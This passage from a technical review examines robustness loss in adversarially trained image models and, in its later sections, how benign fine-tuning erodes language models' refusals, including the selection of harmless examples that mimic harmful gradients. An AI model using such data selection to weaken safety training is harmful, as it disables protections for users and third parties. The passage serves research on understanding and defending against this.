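This favours weights for which the loss on attacked images stays low even when the weights change slightly. In Xu and Zhang's runs, it limited the late growth in curvature and gradient variance and reduced the gap between robust performance on training and test images. It also left the training loss higher, which they interpret as a sign that the method penalises sharpness too heavily. They suggest a more selective penalty that does not apply to the directions needed to learn robust features.

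The result supports their account but doesn't prove it. A method that makes a network fit its training images less closely will often reduce overfitting for that reason alone. Xu and Zhang also trained networks with extra automatically labelled images, which usually improved robust performance without keeping curvature as low. Low curvature may be one way to avoid robust overfitting, but it doesn't seem necessary.

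### Sharpness under a constant learning rate

Feng and Paudice found that curvature can also fall during adversarial training. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet and a vision transformer, using full batches, squared loss and a constant learning rate $\eta$. In ordinary training, the largest eigenvalue typically rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there, a pattern called the edge of stability. In adversarial training, it also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below $2/\eta$.

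The training data change at every step of adversarial training, so Feng and Paudice checked whether this change alone could cause the decline. They replaced the attacks with small random changes, and the eigenvalue behaved as it does in ordinary training. The decline therefore depends on the changes being adversarial.

A toy model suggests how this might happen. The model outputs $b(a+z)$ for an input $z$, with parameters $a$ and $b$, and its only training example has input 0 and target 0. Ordinary training can fit the example by bringing $a$ to zero while $b$ stays large. The curvature of the loss is then $b^2$, and Feng and Paudice show that it ends up close to $2/\eta$ for suitable starting points. But $b$ is also the slope of the output with respect to the input, so an attacker can change the output a lot with a small change to the input. Adversarial training has to bring $b$ to zero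 instead, which leaves a curvature of $(|a|+c)^2$ for attack radius $c$. This curvature is small because $a$ also ends up small.

Large constant steps have a drawback when there are many weak features. For logistic regression, Feng and Paudice construct an example with one strong feature and very many weak features, each smaller than the attack radius. Gradient descent keeps pushing the weak features' weights past zero, much as a single step of adversarial training did in the earlier worked example. For any training budget above a minimum length, there is a dataset of this kind on which no constant learning rate brings the adversarial loss below a fixed positive level within that budget. If training continues indefinitely, the loss on that dataset keeps rising again from time to time.

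The falling curvature in Feng and Paudice's runs doesn't directly contradict Xu and Zhang's measurements, because the two teams used different losses and optimisers, and Xu and Zhang lowered the learning rate during training. But it is evidence against rising curvature being a general feature of adversarial training, and it makes the lower learning rate a more likely cause of the rise Xu and Zhang saw. A researcher could test this by lowering the rate partway through one of Feng and Paudice's runs and tracking both sharpness and robust test accuracy. Feng and Paudice report only sharpness in their main experiments, so those results don't show whether the networks whose curvature fell also avoided robust overfitting.

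## Fine-tuning image models and keeping their robustness

The rise and fall in robustness on Caltech-256, described in the opening section, comes from a study by Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, with seven methods. They measured robustness on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, a set of 200 bird species and a set of dog breeds. They also ran tests on drawings, sketches and other changes of style, and the study covers 231 models in all.

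Li and colleagues attacked the models using projected gradient descent with 15 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255. They did this every 50 training steps at first, because measuring once per epoch would have missed the peak in robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy began to fall near step 400, while clean accuracy was still climbing towards about 90%. As in training from scratch, growing confidence is unlikely to have caused the fall.

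Accuracy on images in an unfamiliar style, by contrast, rose and then stayed roughly level, so a developer who tested only for changes of style would not have noticed the loss of adversarial robustness.

The radius of 1/255 is very small, but ordinary models have little robustness to measure at larger radii. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers built on three ordinary pre-trained encoders at 8/255, and robust accuracy was 0% on all three datasets they tried. The decline on Caltech-256 is therefore a loss of the slight robustness that ordinary models have, and it doesn't show how fast a model loses robustness gained through adversarial training.

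### Which parameters move

For each method and dataset, Li and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy at every checkpoint, kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the method offers better trade-offs between the two.

| Method | What it trains, besides the new last layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
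|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Existing bias terms | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | Small added modules in compressed form | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | Added scaling factors | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | Small added modules | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
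| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | Nothing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and that methods working in or around the attention layers suit complex ones. The table supports this only weakly. BitFit comes first on two datasets and within 0.01 of first on the other three, while LoRA and Adapter, which also work around attention, have the smallest areas on Caltech-256. (The paper's abstract puts Compacter 57.5% above average on Caltech-256. The table gives 24%, and 57.5% is the figure for dogs.)

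The number of trained parameters doesn't predict the result either, since the methods that train the most and the fewest both do poorly. Because the area uses the best checkpoints of a run, a method can score well even if its final checkpoint is poor. Li and colleagues note that BitFit reaches higher peaks than the attention-based methods but then declines faster, so its advantage depends on stopping training early enough.

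The task seems to affect robustness at least as much as the fine-tuning method does. On CIFAR-10, robustness stayed fairly stable while the model gained its last two points of accuracy, but on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets, it fell sharply over roughly the last ten points. Li and colleagues suggest that telling similar classes apart forces a model to use finer and more fragile details.

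### An error in the toy model

Li and colleagues offer a small calculation to explain the decline, but it contains a mistake. In their model, an input has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and variance 1, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The pre-trained classifier gives each feature a weight of $1/d$, and fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of these weights.

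The score in favour of the correct label then has mean $\mu(d+k)/d$. The paper gives its variance as $(d+k)/d^2$, which treats the second helping of each updated feature as a fresh, independent measurement. It is the same feature with twice the weight, so its variance is $4/d^2$ instead of $2/d^2$. Adding the $d-k$ features that kept their old weight gives

$$\frac{4k + (d-k)}{d^2} = \frac{d+3k}{d^2}$$

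For 99% accuracy, the mean must be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac{2.33\,\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

The paper has $2.33/\sqrt{d+k}$ instead. By that formula, full fine-tuning ($k=d$) lets the model reach 99% with features 29% weaker, from which Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning makes the model more vulnerable. In the corrected formula, the requirement at $k=d$ is $2.33/\sqrt d$, the same as before fine-tuning. Updating every weight only doubles the classifier, which doesn't change its decision on any input, attacked or not.

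Partial updates make the toy classifier slightly worse. With $d=100$, $\mu=0.3$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.2, clean accuracy is 99.9% and robust accuracy is 84.1%, both before fine-tuning and after a full update. At $k=33$, which is close to the worst case, clean accuracy is 99.8% and robust accuracy is 82.7%. No value of $k$ raises accuracy above its starting value, so the toy classifier can't represent a run in which accuracy rises while robustness falls.

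Even without the algebraic error, this calculation wouldn't explain the measured decline. The strength $\mu$ is a property of the data, so fine-tuning can't change it. The setup also includes a strong feature, but the classifier gives it zero weight before and after fine-tuning, so no weight shifts from strong features to weak ones. That shift may well be what happens in real fine-tuning, and the earlier logistic example does produce it. These problems with the calculation don't affect the measurement of the decline itself.

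### What a robust model passes on

A developer can instead start from an adversarially trained encoder. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two such models without further adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack.

| Robust source and new task | Last layer only | All layers | Last layer first, then all |
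|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to clothing | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% | 95.0% / 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to outdoor scenes | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet to clothing | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet to outdoor scenes | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

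With the CIFAR-100 model, full fine-tuning bought up to 23 points of clean accuracy and destroyed most of the robustness. With the ImageNet model the pattern reversed, and on clothing the frozen encoder kept no robustness at all. (The two sources take images of different sizes, so their rows shouldn't be compared with each other.)

The likely reason is that the ImageNet encoder had learned to be stable on large photographs, and enlarged 28-pixel pictures of clothing look very different. Nern and colleagues found that attacks could move the encoder's features by an average distance of 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on the clothing images. Full fine-tuning on clothing cut the clothing average to 9.0, whereas fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 model on CIFAR-10 raised that model's average from 0.98 to 8.93. A benign step can therefore add stability that the encoder lacked on the new data or erode stability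 it already had. This fits the one-step formula, in which a step can widen or narrow the gap.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found the same dependence on the task at a radius of 8/255. On Caltech-256, which resembles ImageNet, linear probing on clean images kept at least 20 points more robustness than any of the five other methods they tried, at similar accuracy, but it had no clear advantage on CIFAR-10. They also calculated how much of a model's robustness after adversarial fine-tuning it would still have had after clean fine-tuning. For a Swin transformer on Caltech-256, this inherited share was 87% with linear probing and about 1% with full fine-tuning.

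According to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), among encoders without adversarial training, those that lost less accuracy under attack on ImageNet mostly also lost less under attack on new tasks after linear probing. Developers can use the ImageNet results to choose between encoders, but the one they choose isn't necessarily robust.

### What the bound of Nern and colleagues guarantees

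Let $\phi(x)$ be the encoder's features and $W_j$ the last layer's weights for class $j$. For cross-entropy loss, Nern and colleagues prove that the average adversarial gap on any set of $n$ images is at most

$$2\,\max_j \|W_j\|_2 \;\cdot\; \frac1n\sum_{i}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi(x_i)\|_2$$

The second factor is the average feature movement quoted above. If an attack can't move the features far and the last layer doesn't amplify the movement much, the loss can't rise much. The bound is loose, since for the CIFAR-100 model on CIFAR-10 it is about 8.6 (the largest weight norm is 4.4 and the average movement 0.98), while the measured gap was 0.74.

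A second theorem covers single images. If $f_j$ is the score for class $j$ and the model predicts class $y$, no attack within the radius can change the prediction as long as the features never move further than

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y-f_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

Rescaling the weights does not change this ratio. The condition is conservative, because 13.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images met it, while 42.2% survived the attack.

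Both results depend on the *largest* possible movement of the features, which Nern and colleagues estimated with an attack that may have found a smaller one. Every image that met the condition survived their tests, but certifying robustness would require a proven upper limit on the movement. The theorems also describe one fixed encoder. After full fine-tuning, the developer needs to measure again, because the distance measured beforehand didn't predict how much robustness would survive.

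The measurement is most useful before linear probing because it needs only unlabelled images from the new task. With the ImageNet model, average movements of 2.75, 15.7 and 53.2 corresponded to robust accuracies of 85%, 16% and 0%, respectively.

An encoder can do moderately well against attacks on its features and still leave its classifier vulnerable. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested an encoder that had been fine-tuned to keep the features of attacked images close to those of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, its classifier had 73% accuracy under an attack that moved the features as far as possible, but 2% under an attack on the classifier's own loss. This is compatible with the theorems, because a short movement towards another class does more harm than a long one in an irrelevant direction. Testing an encoder advertised as robust therefore requires attacking the finished system directly.

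### Freezing the encoder or most of its layers

In the one-step formula, the gain in clean loss and the change in the gap are both sums over the trained parameters. Freezing a layer removes its terms from both sums. If the whole encoder is frozen, a benign step can widen the gap only through the last layer, for example by putting more weight on features that an attacker can change.

Linear probing is the fastest option. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025), linear probing of a Swin transformer on clean Caltech-256 images took 0.71 hours, compared with 2.26 hours for full fine-tuning. But linear probing lowers clean accuracy whenever the old features don't fit the new task.

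A compromise is to train only a few well-chosen layers. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) retrained a robust CIFAR-10 network on clean images, starting with the last layers and including more of the earlier ones each time. The network stayed robust when they retrained only the last layers, but its robustness dropped suddenly as they included more.

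The safest layer to fine-tune may not be near the output. In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) change the weights of one layer at a time by up to 10%, in the most harmful direction they can find, and measure how much the loss on adversarial images rises. They then fine-tune only the least sensitive layer on clean images and interpolate between the old and new weights. Clean accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on three small-image datasets, and robustness stayed the same or improved slightly.

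The one-step analysis shows why the choice of layer helps. At a smooth minimum of the attacked loss, a clean step in any layer changes that loss only at second order, through its curvature in that layer. A step in a layer with little curvature can therefore lower the clean loss while barely raising the attacked loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that their measure limits the damage, but only for the true worst case and for weights that stay within the 10%. Their calculation holds the attacked images fixed and takes a limited number of steps, so the result is an estimate and may be too low.

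Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, combine this with adversarial training. They first fine-tune adversarially, with a very small learning rate for the encoder, then retrain the least sensitive layers on clean images. This is the defence mentioned earlier, which gained 27 points of robust accuracy against attacks made on the public encoder and lost 13 points of clean accuracy. Lei and colleagues avoid the conflict between the clean and robust objectives by using separate encoders for them and giving more weight to whichever is more confident. However, every image has to pass through three encoders, and an attacker who knows the weighting rule can try to manipulate the confidence.

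### Matching the old model's features

Instead of freezing the encoder, a developer can train it while penalising the distance between its new features and the original ones. Shafahi and colleagues did this when adapting a robust CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10, using only clean images. They tested the adapted model against attacks with a radius of 8/255.

| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
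|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Encoder frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |

A penalty of 0.005 gave the same robustness as freezing and seven more points of clean accuracy. Beyond that point, each further gain in accuracy greatly reduced robustness. The method needs no attacks during training, and the developer can compute the old features once and store them. Shafahi and colleagues could not use random cropping and shifting with stored features, because the features no longer matched the altered images.

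The penalty has no effect until the features have moved, so it does not change the conflict in the first step and only restrains later steps. It also compares features only at clean images, and two encoders that agree there can still react differently to an attack. The robust accuracies in the table show that the method worked in this case, but the penalty does not guarantee robustness.

Choosing data that resemble the original training set may limit the drift in a similar way. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on 100,000 labelled ImageNet pictures slightly lowered its accuracy on other tasks, while fine-tuning it on 100,000 noisy image-caption pairs from the web slightly raised it. The trial measured only clean accuracy, so we can only guess whether the result extends to robustness.

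### Continuing adversarial training

Adversarial fine-tuning updates the model with the gradient of the attacked loss instead of the clean gradient. If each input has a single best attack, a small enough full-batch step lowers the attacked loss on the training images, but it raises the clean loss when the two gradients conflict. Zhao and Bagchi's results for a Swin transformer with adversarial pre-training, at a radius of 8/255, are among the best recent figures. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a 10-step attack.

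| What the fine-tuning updates | Caltech-256 | Dogs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76.3% / 50.2% | 65.3% / 24.5% | 91.5% / 60.1% |
| Last layer only | 85.8% / 53.4% | 88.0% / 34.2% | 85.5% / 35.2% |
| Bias terms and last layer | 83.5% / 57.4% | 86.2% / 37.2% | 90.0% / 52.7% |
| Adapter modules and last layer | 83.2% / 57.8% | 85.0% / 36.8% | 92.1% / 58.9% |

Adapters are at or near the top for robustness on all three, so they are a sensible default when the starting model is robust. The robustness figures are each run's best result on test images, so they are slightly optimistic. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the adapter's result on dogs fell to 29.2%.

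Full fine-tuning does much better if the developer first trains the last layer adversarially with the encoder frozen, as Hua and colleagues propose. In Zhao and Bagchi's experiments on dog images, this raised clean accuracy from 65% to 86% and robust accuracy from 24.5% to 36.6%. A last layer with random weights presumably sends misleading gradients into the encoder early in training and damages useful features.

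Generating the attacks takes most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, a seven-step attack raised the time for full fine-tuning from 2.26 to 13.5 hours and for linear probing from 0.71 to 12 hours, so training fewer parameters saves little. Using a single-step attack instead cut the time to a quarter and lowered robustness by 1.4 points on average. Single-step training from scratch can make robustness collapse suddenly. That did not happen in fine-tuning at a perturbation size of 8/255, but it did in full fine-tuning at 16/255. All these runs started from models that were already robust.

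Getting a robust model from fine-tuning is harder when the pretrained model isn't already robust. Hua and colleagues found that, from such a start, no method that trains only a small part of the network got above 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, even with adversarial fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) shows that adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network can also fail, because the attacks keep the model from learning the task. With an attack radius of 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256 and past epoch 30 on a set of aircraft pictures.

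One remedy is to start with clean images and raise the perturbation radius gradually, so that the model learns the clean task first. For an ordinary Swin model on aircraft, this raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Where training at a fixed radius had already worked, the schedule mostly improved clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness. On dogs, clean accuracy rose by 11 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.6.

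Developers who must also protect particular inputs can penalize differences between the new and old models' scores on attacked images, as robustness-congruent training does.

### Stopping at the robustness peak

Early stopping ends the run when further steps would do more harm than good, without changing the steps themselves. In the one-step formula, this is roughly when the gap at the chosen radius starts to grow faster than the clean loss falls. A larger radius gives the gap more weight, so robustness will probably peak sooner, and stopping at the peak for 1/255 may be too late for an attacker with a radius of 4/255.

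On Caltech-256, stopping at the peak would have kept robust accuracy at about 25% instead of 10%, but clean accuracy would probably have been roughly ten points lower.

Monitoring also adds computation. Attacking 1,000 held-out images with 15 steps takes as much computation as about 230 training steps with batches of 64, and doing so every 50 steps up to step 700 would take as much as more than 3,000 training steps. Using 200 images cuts this to a fifth, and the standard error at 25% accuracy under attack is about three percentage points, small enough to detect a fall to 10%. The developer should then attack the chosen checkpoint again on images that weren't used to choose it.

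## Benign fine-tuning of language models and the loss of refusals

A chat model that refuses harmful requests can start answering them after a short round of fine-tuning on harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that ordinary instruction data can have this effect. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson showed that the choice of examples matters. They selected 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's gradients or internal features, and fine-tuning on the selected examples weakened refusals.

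Newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

General instruction data weakened refusals the most. LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers, did so in all 21 runs on seven of the models, by a median of 22 points. Maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, although the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs with different random seeds but otherwise identical settings differed by as much as 26 points, so a single run is weak evidence of a dataset's effect.

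### What the tests measure

Most of these studies test the model with plain harmful requests from a fixed list and use another language model to judge the answers. Fewer use optimised prompts, as Pandey and colleagues did, so the explanations below are mostly based on tests with plain requests.

The classifier used to judge a model's answers can also be wrong. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some models answered them with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these useless answers unsafe. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have concluded that the models had become less safe, when they had actually become less coherent.

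The choice of measure matters even when the answers are coherent. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers did not track the rate of compliance well. A model can comply with a request without giving dangerous help, so an evaluator should report both rates and read a sample of the answers.

### Gradient conflict between examples

Let $R(\theta)$ be the refusal loss, the average loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, and let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. With a small learning rate, plain gradient descent follows a smooth path, $d\theta/dt = -g(\theta)$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The chain rule then gives

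$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -\nabla R \cdot g$$

The refusal loss rises exactly while the dot product of the two gradients is negative, meaning that they conflict. This is true whatever causes the conflict, so the competing explanations differ in the cause they propose.

One explanation is that particular training examples cause the loss of refusals. The fine-tuning gradient is an average over the training examples, and some may push the parameters much harder against refusal than others. He, Xia and Henderson's gradient method selects harmless examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of harmful training data.

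Springer and colleagues tested 100 Alpaca examples selected this way on two other models, with a judge that scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.70 when trained on the selected examples and 1.76 when trained on 100 random ones. With LoRA, the same model scored no higher on the selected examples (1.18) than on the random ones (1.31). A weaker effect is unsurprising because He, Xia and Henderson had selected the examples using a different model.

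In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give every training example a risk score instead of picking out a small group. They train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on preferences for safe answers. Each copy defines a direction in parameter space. An example's score measures how much more a single gradient step on it points towards the harmful copy than towards the safe one. They rescale the step within each weight matrix because examples with short answers otherwise tended to score too high.

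If a few conflicting examples caused the whole problem, avoiding them should preserve refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The paper ranked the examples with He, Xia and Henderson's gradient method and with a second method from Guan and colleagues (2025). It also tested two versions of the model with extra safety training. The table gives attack success rates on plain harmful requests.

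| Starting model | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting, 2024 method | 100 least conflicting, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-conflict examples did less harm in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points. Guo and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they describe the harm as comparable and conclude that gradient conflict isn't the primary cause. More than half of the attacks still succeeded after fine-tuning on the low-conflict examples, so choosing examples this way is a poor defence on its own.

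The result also doesn't rule out conflict. The least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict somewhat. Both methods also rank examples before training, but the gradients change with every step.

### Curvature coupling

In the second explanation, the conflict can be absent at the start. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model, with parameters $\theta^*$, is already optimal for the safe behaviour, so the refusal loss has zero gradient and no training example conflicts with it at first.

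To see how conflict can develop, differentiate the path $d\theta/dt = -g(\theta)$ once more:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -(\nabla g)\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (\nabla g)\,g$$

A Taylor expansion around the start gives

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

with $g$ and $\nabla g$ taken at $\theta^*$. The first term is the initial direction of training. The second bends the path, because the fine-tuning gradient changes as the parameters move.

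For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and only $v$ affects refusals. Let the fine-tuning loss be $u + auv$, with both parameters starting at zero. The gradient $g$ is initially $(1, 0)$, so training at first moves only $u$. As $u$ changes, the gradient gains a $v$ component, because $(\nabla g)g = (0, a)$. After a short training time $t$, $v$ is about $at^2/2$. If moving $v$ raises the refusal loss by $\tfrac12\lambda v^2$, the increase is about $\lambda a^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

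The general theorem uses the Fisher information matrix $F$ for the safe behaviour. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace, and $P$ projects onto that subspace. Springer and colleagues require three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the top $d$ eigenvalues is at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient barely points into the sensitive subspace, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
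- **Curvature coupling.** The path bends into that subspace, with $\|F^{1/2}P(\nabla g)g\| \ge \gamma$.

Applying $F^{1/2}P$ to the expansion and using the triangle inequality gives

$$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\| \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. The loss of safe behaviour is at least half the square of the left-hand side, minus a remainder of order $\|\theta(t)-\theta^*\|^3$. If the squared-time term dominates, the result is a lower bound of about $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

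The matrix $\nabla g$ is the parameter Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, so it couples parameter directions to each other, whereas the mixed second derivative couples parameters to inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how an update changes resistance to optimised prompts.

### Gaps in the fourth-power bound

Springer and colleagues give the bound in their main text as $\Omega(\lambda\gamma^2t^4)$, meaning at least some constant times that expression, but $\gamma$ already includes $\lambda$. In the two-parameter example, $\gamma = \sqrt\lambda\,a$, so $\gamma^2t^4/8$ equals the true damage of $\lambda a^2t^4/8$. Another factor of $\lambda$ would overstate the damage a hundredfold if $\lambda$ were 100. The proof in their appendix has the correct expression, $\gamma^2t^4$. The error in the main text changes how the bound depends on sharpness but doesn't affect the fourth power of time.

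The remainder is a more serious problem. Training initially moves the parameters a distance proportional to $t$, so the remainder can be as large as $Ct^3$ for some constant $C$. For small $t$, this is larger than any fixed multiple of $t^4$, so the lower bound is negative until $t$ exceeds $8C/\gamma^2$, even with perfect initial orthogonality. In the theorem, the fourth-power law holds for all times from zero up to some limit, but the proof supports it only in a later window, and only if the expansion is still accurate then.

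Drift into the sensitive subspace also does not always cause damage. Suppose the refusal loss in the example rises by $\tfrac12\lambda(v-cu^2)^2$ instead. The Fisher matrix at the start is the same, so all three conditions still hold. But the parameter settings that preserve refusals now lie on the curve $v = cu^2$, and if $c = a/2$, training follows that curve and the fourth-power term vanishes.

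In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider sensitive directions that rotate during training, and they require the coupling to outweigh the rotation, which excludes the curved valley. In the main text, however, they say that rotation adds only constant factors and lower-order corrections, and they call the damage inevitable. The damage is inevitable only under conditions that a developer would have to check for the particular model and dataset.

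### What the experiments on curvature show

Springer and colleagues found that a few large eigenvalues dominated the spectra of their Fisher information matrices. They estimated each matrix from 100 safe answers. With one gradient per answer, such a matrix can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so part of the low-rank structure comes from the sample size.

They also computed an overlap score for seven datasets. The score is $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the total weight change after a random projection to 4,096 dimensions. It estimates how far fine-tuning moved the weights in sensitive directions. A developer can compute it before running a safety test, but only after fine-tuning.

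With full fine-tuning, the score separated the more harmful datasets from the benign ones fairly well. The clearest cases contained bad medical advice or risky financial advice, so they weren't benign in the ordinary sense. The score did not identify the 100 Alpaca examples selected by gradient, which looked harmless but did considerable damage. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

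The final overlap also can't show how it arose, because a path that points into the sensitive subspace from the beginning can produce the same score as one that bends into it later. Springer and colleagues did not measure $(\nabla g)g$, which they thought would take too much compute, and did not test whether damage grew with the fourth power of time. Their experiments therefore support the idea that some parameter directions matter more for refusals, but don't show that curvature steers training into them.

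Measurements during training only partly fit the theory. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B as they fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless examples. Its safety score first fell from about 5 to 4 and then collapsed to below 1, which resembles the slow start and rapid loss that the theory predicts. But the parameters moved towards the harmful copy fastest at the start, whereas curvature coupling predicts that they start slowly. This is evidence against the explanation in that run, but it doesn't refute it, because the direction they tracked isn't the same as the Fisher subspace.

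The damage can also shrink as fine-tuning continues. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA on science, maths and reading tasks, safety generally fell during the first two epochs and then improved. By the end of the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. The fourth-power law covers only early training, so developers can't use it to predict whether a model's safety will have recovered by the end.

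### Disrupted output routing

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer leads it to refuse. They call the link between detection and refusal "routing" and locate its failure near the model's output.

Fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs (only 25 training steps) raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. For a version with 256 extra safety examples, the rate rose from 0% to 85.7%, so its perfect starting score did not predict how well its refusals would survive fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B lost robustness to a similar degree.

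The training also reduced other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in the original Llama model. Guo and colleagues are right that refusals suffered far more, but they understate the loss of general ability by calling it mild.

To locate the change, they estimated the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix, using refusals to harmful requests, and took its largest eigenvalue as the sharpness. Fine-tuning raised the sharpness of the last layer's down-projection matrix 11.2-fold, but only 1.2-fold in a comparison using science questions. Sharpness in the middle layers mostly fell.

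The rise may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues build the matrix from the gradients of the log-probability of a fixed refusal. These gradients are close to zero when the model gives that refusal nearly all the probability, and they grow as the refusal becomes less likely. In a model with a single output score, the squared gradient with respect to that score is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. A fall in $p$ from 99% to 96.7% therefore raises it about 11-fold without any separate change in the geometry. This doesn't explain why only the late layers sharpened, so the location of the rise is more informative than its size.

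They then copied internal states between the aligned and fine-tuned models. Replacing the fine-tuned model's state after the last layer with the aligned model's, at the point where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This doesn't show that the last layer is responsible, because the experiment would give a similar result wherever the damage occurred. After the last layer, the model only rescales the state and converts it into word scores, so copying the state copies nearly everything that determines the next word.

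Cao and colleagues provide better evidence for the first half of the explanation. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the aligned model's internal states. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models. A chat model's input ends with a few formatting tokens that mark where its answer begins, so the researchers took readings both at the end of the request and at the last formatting token.

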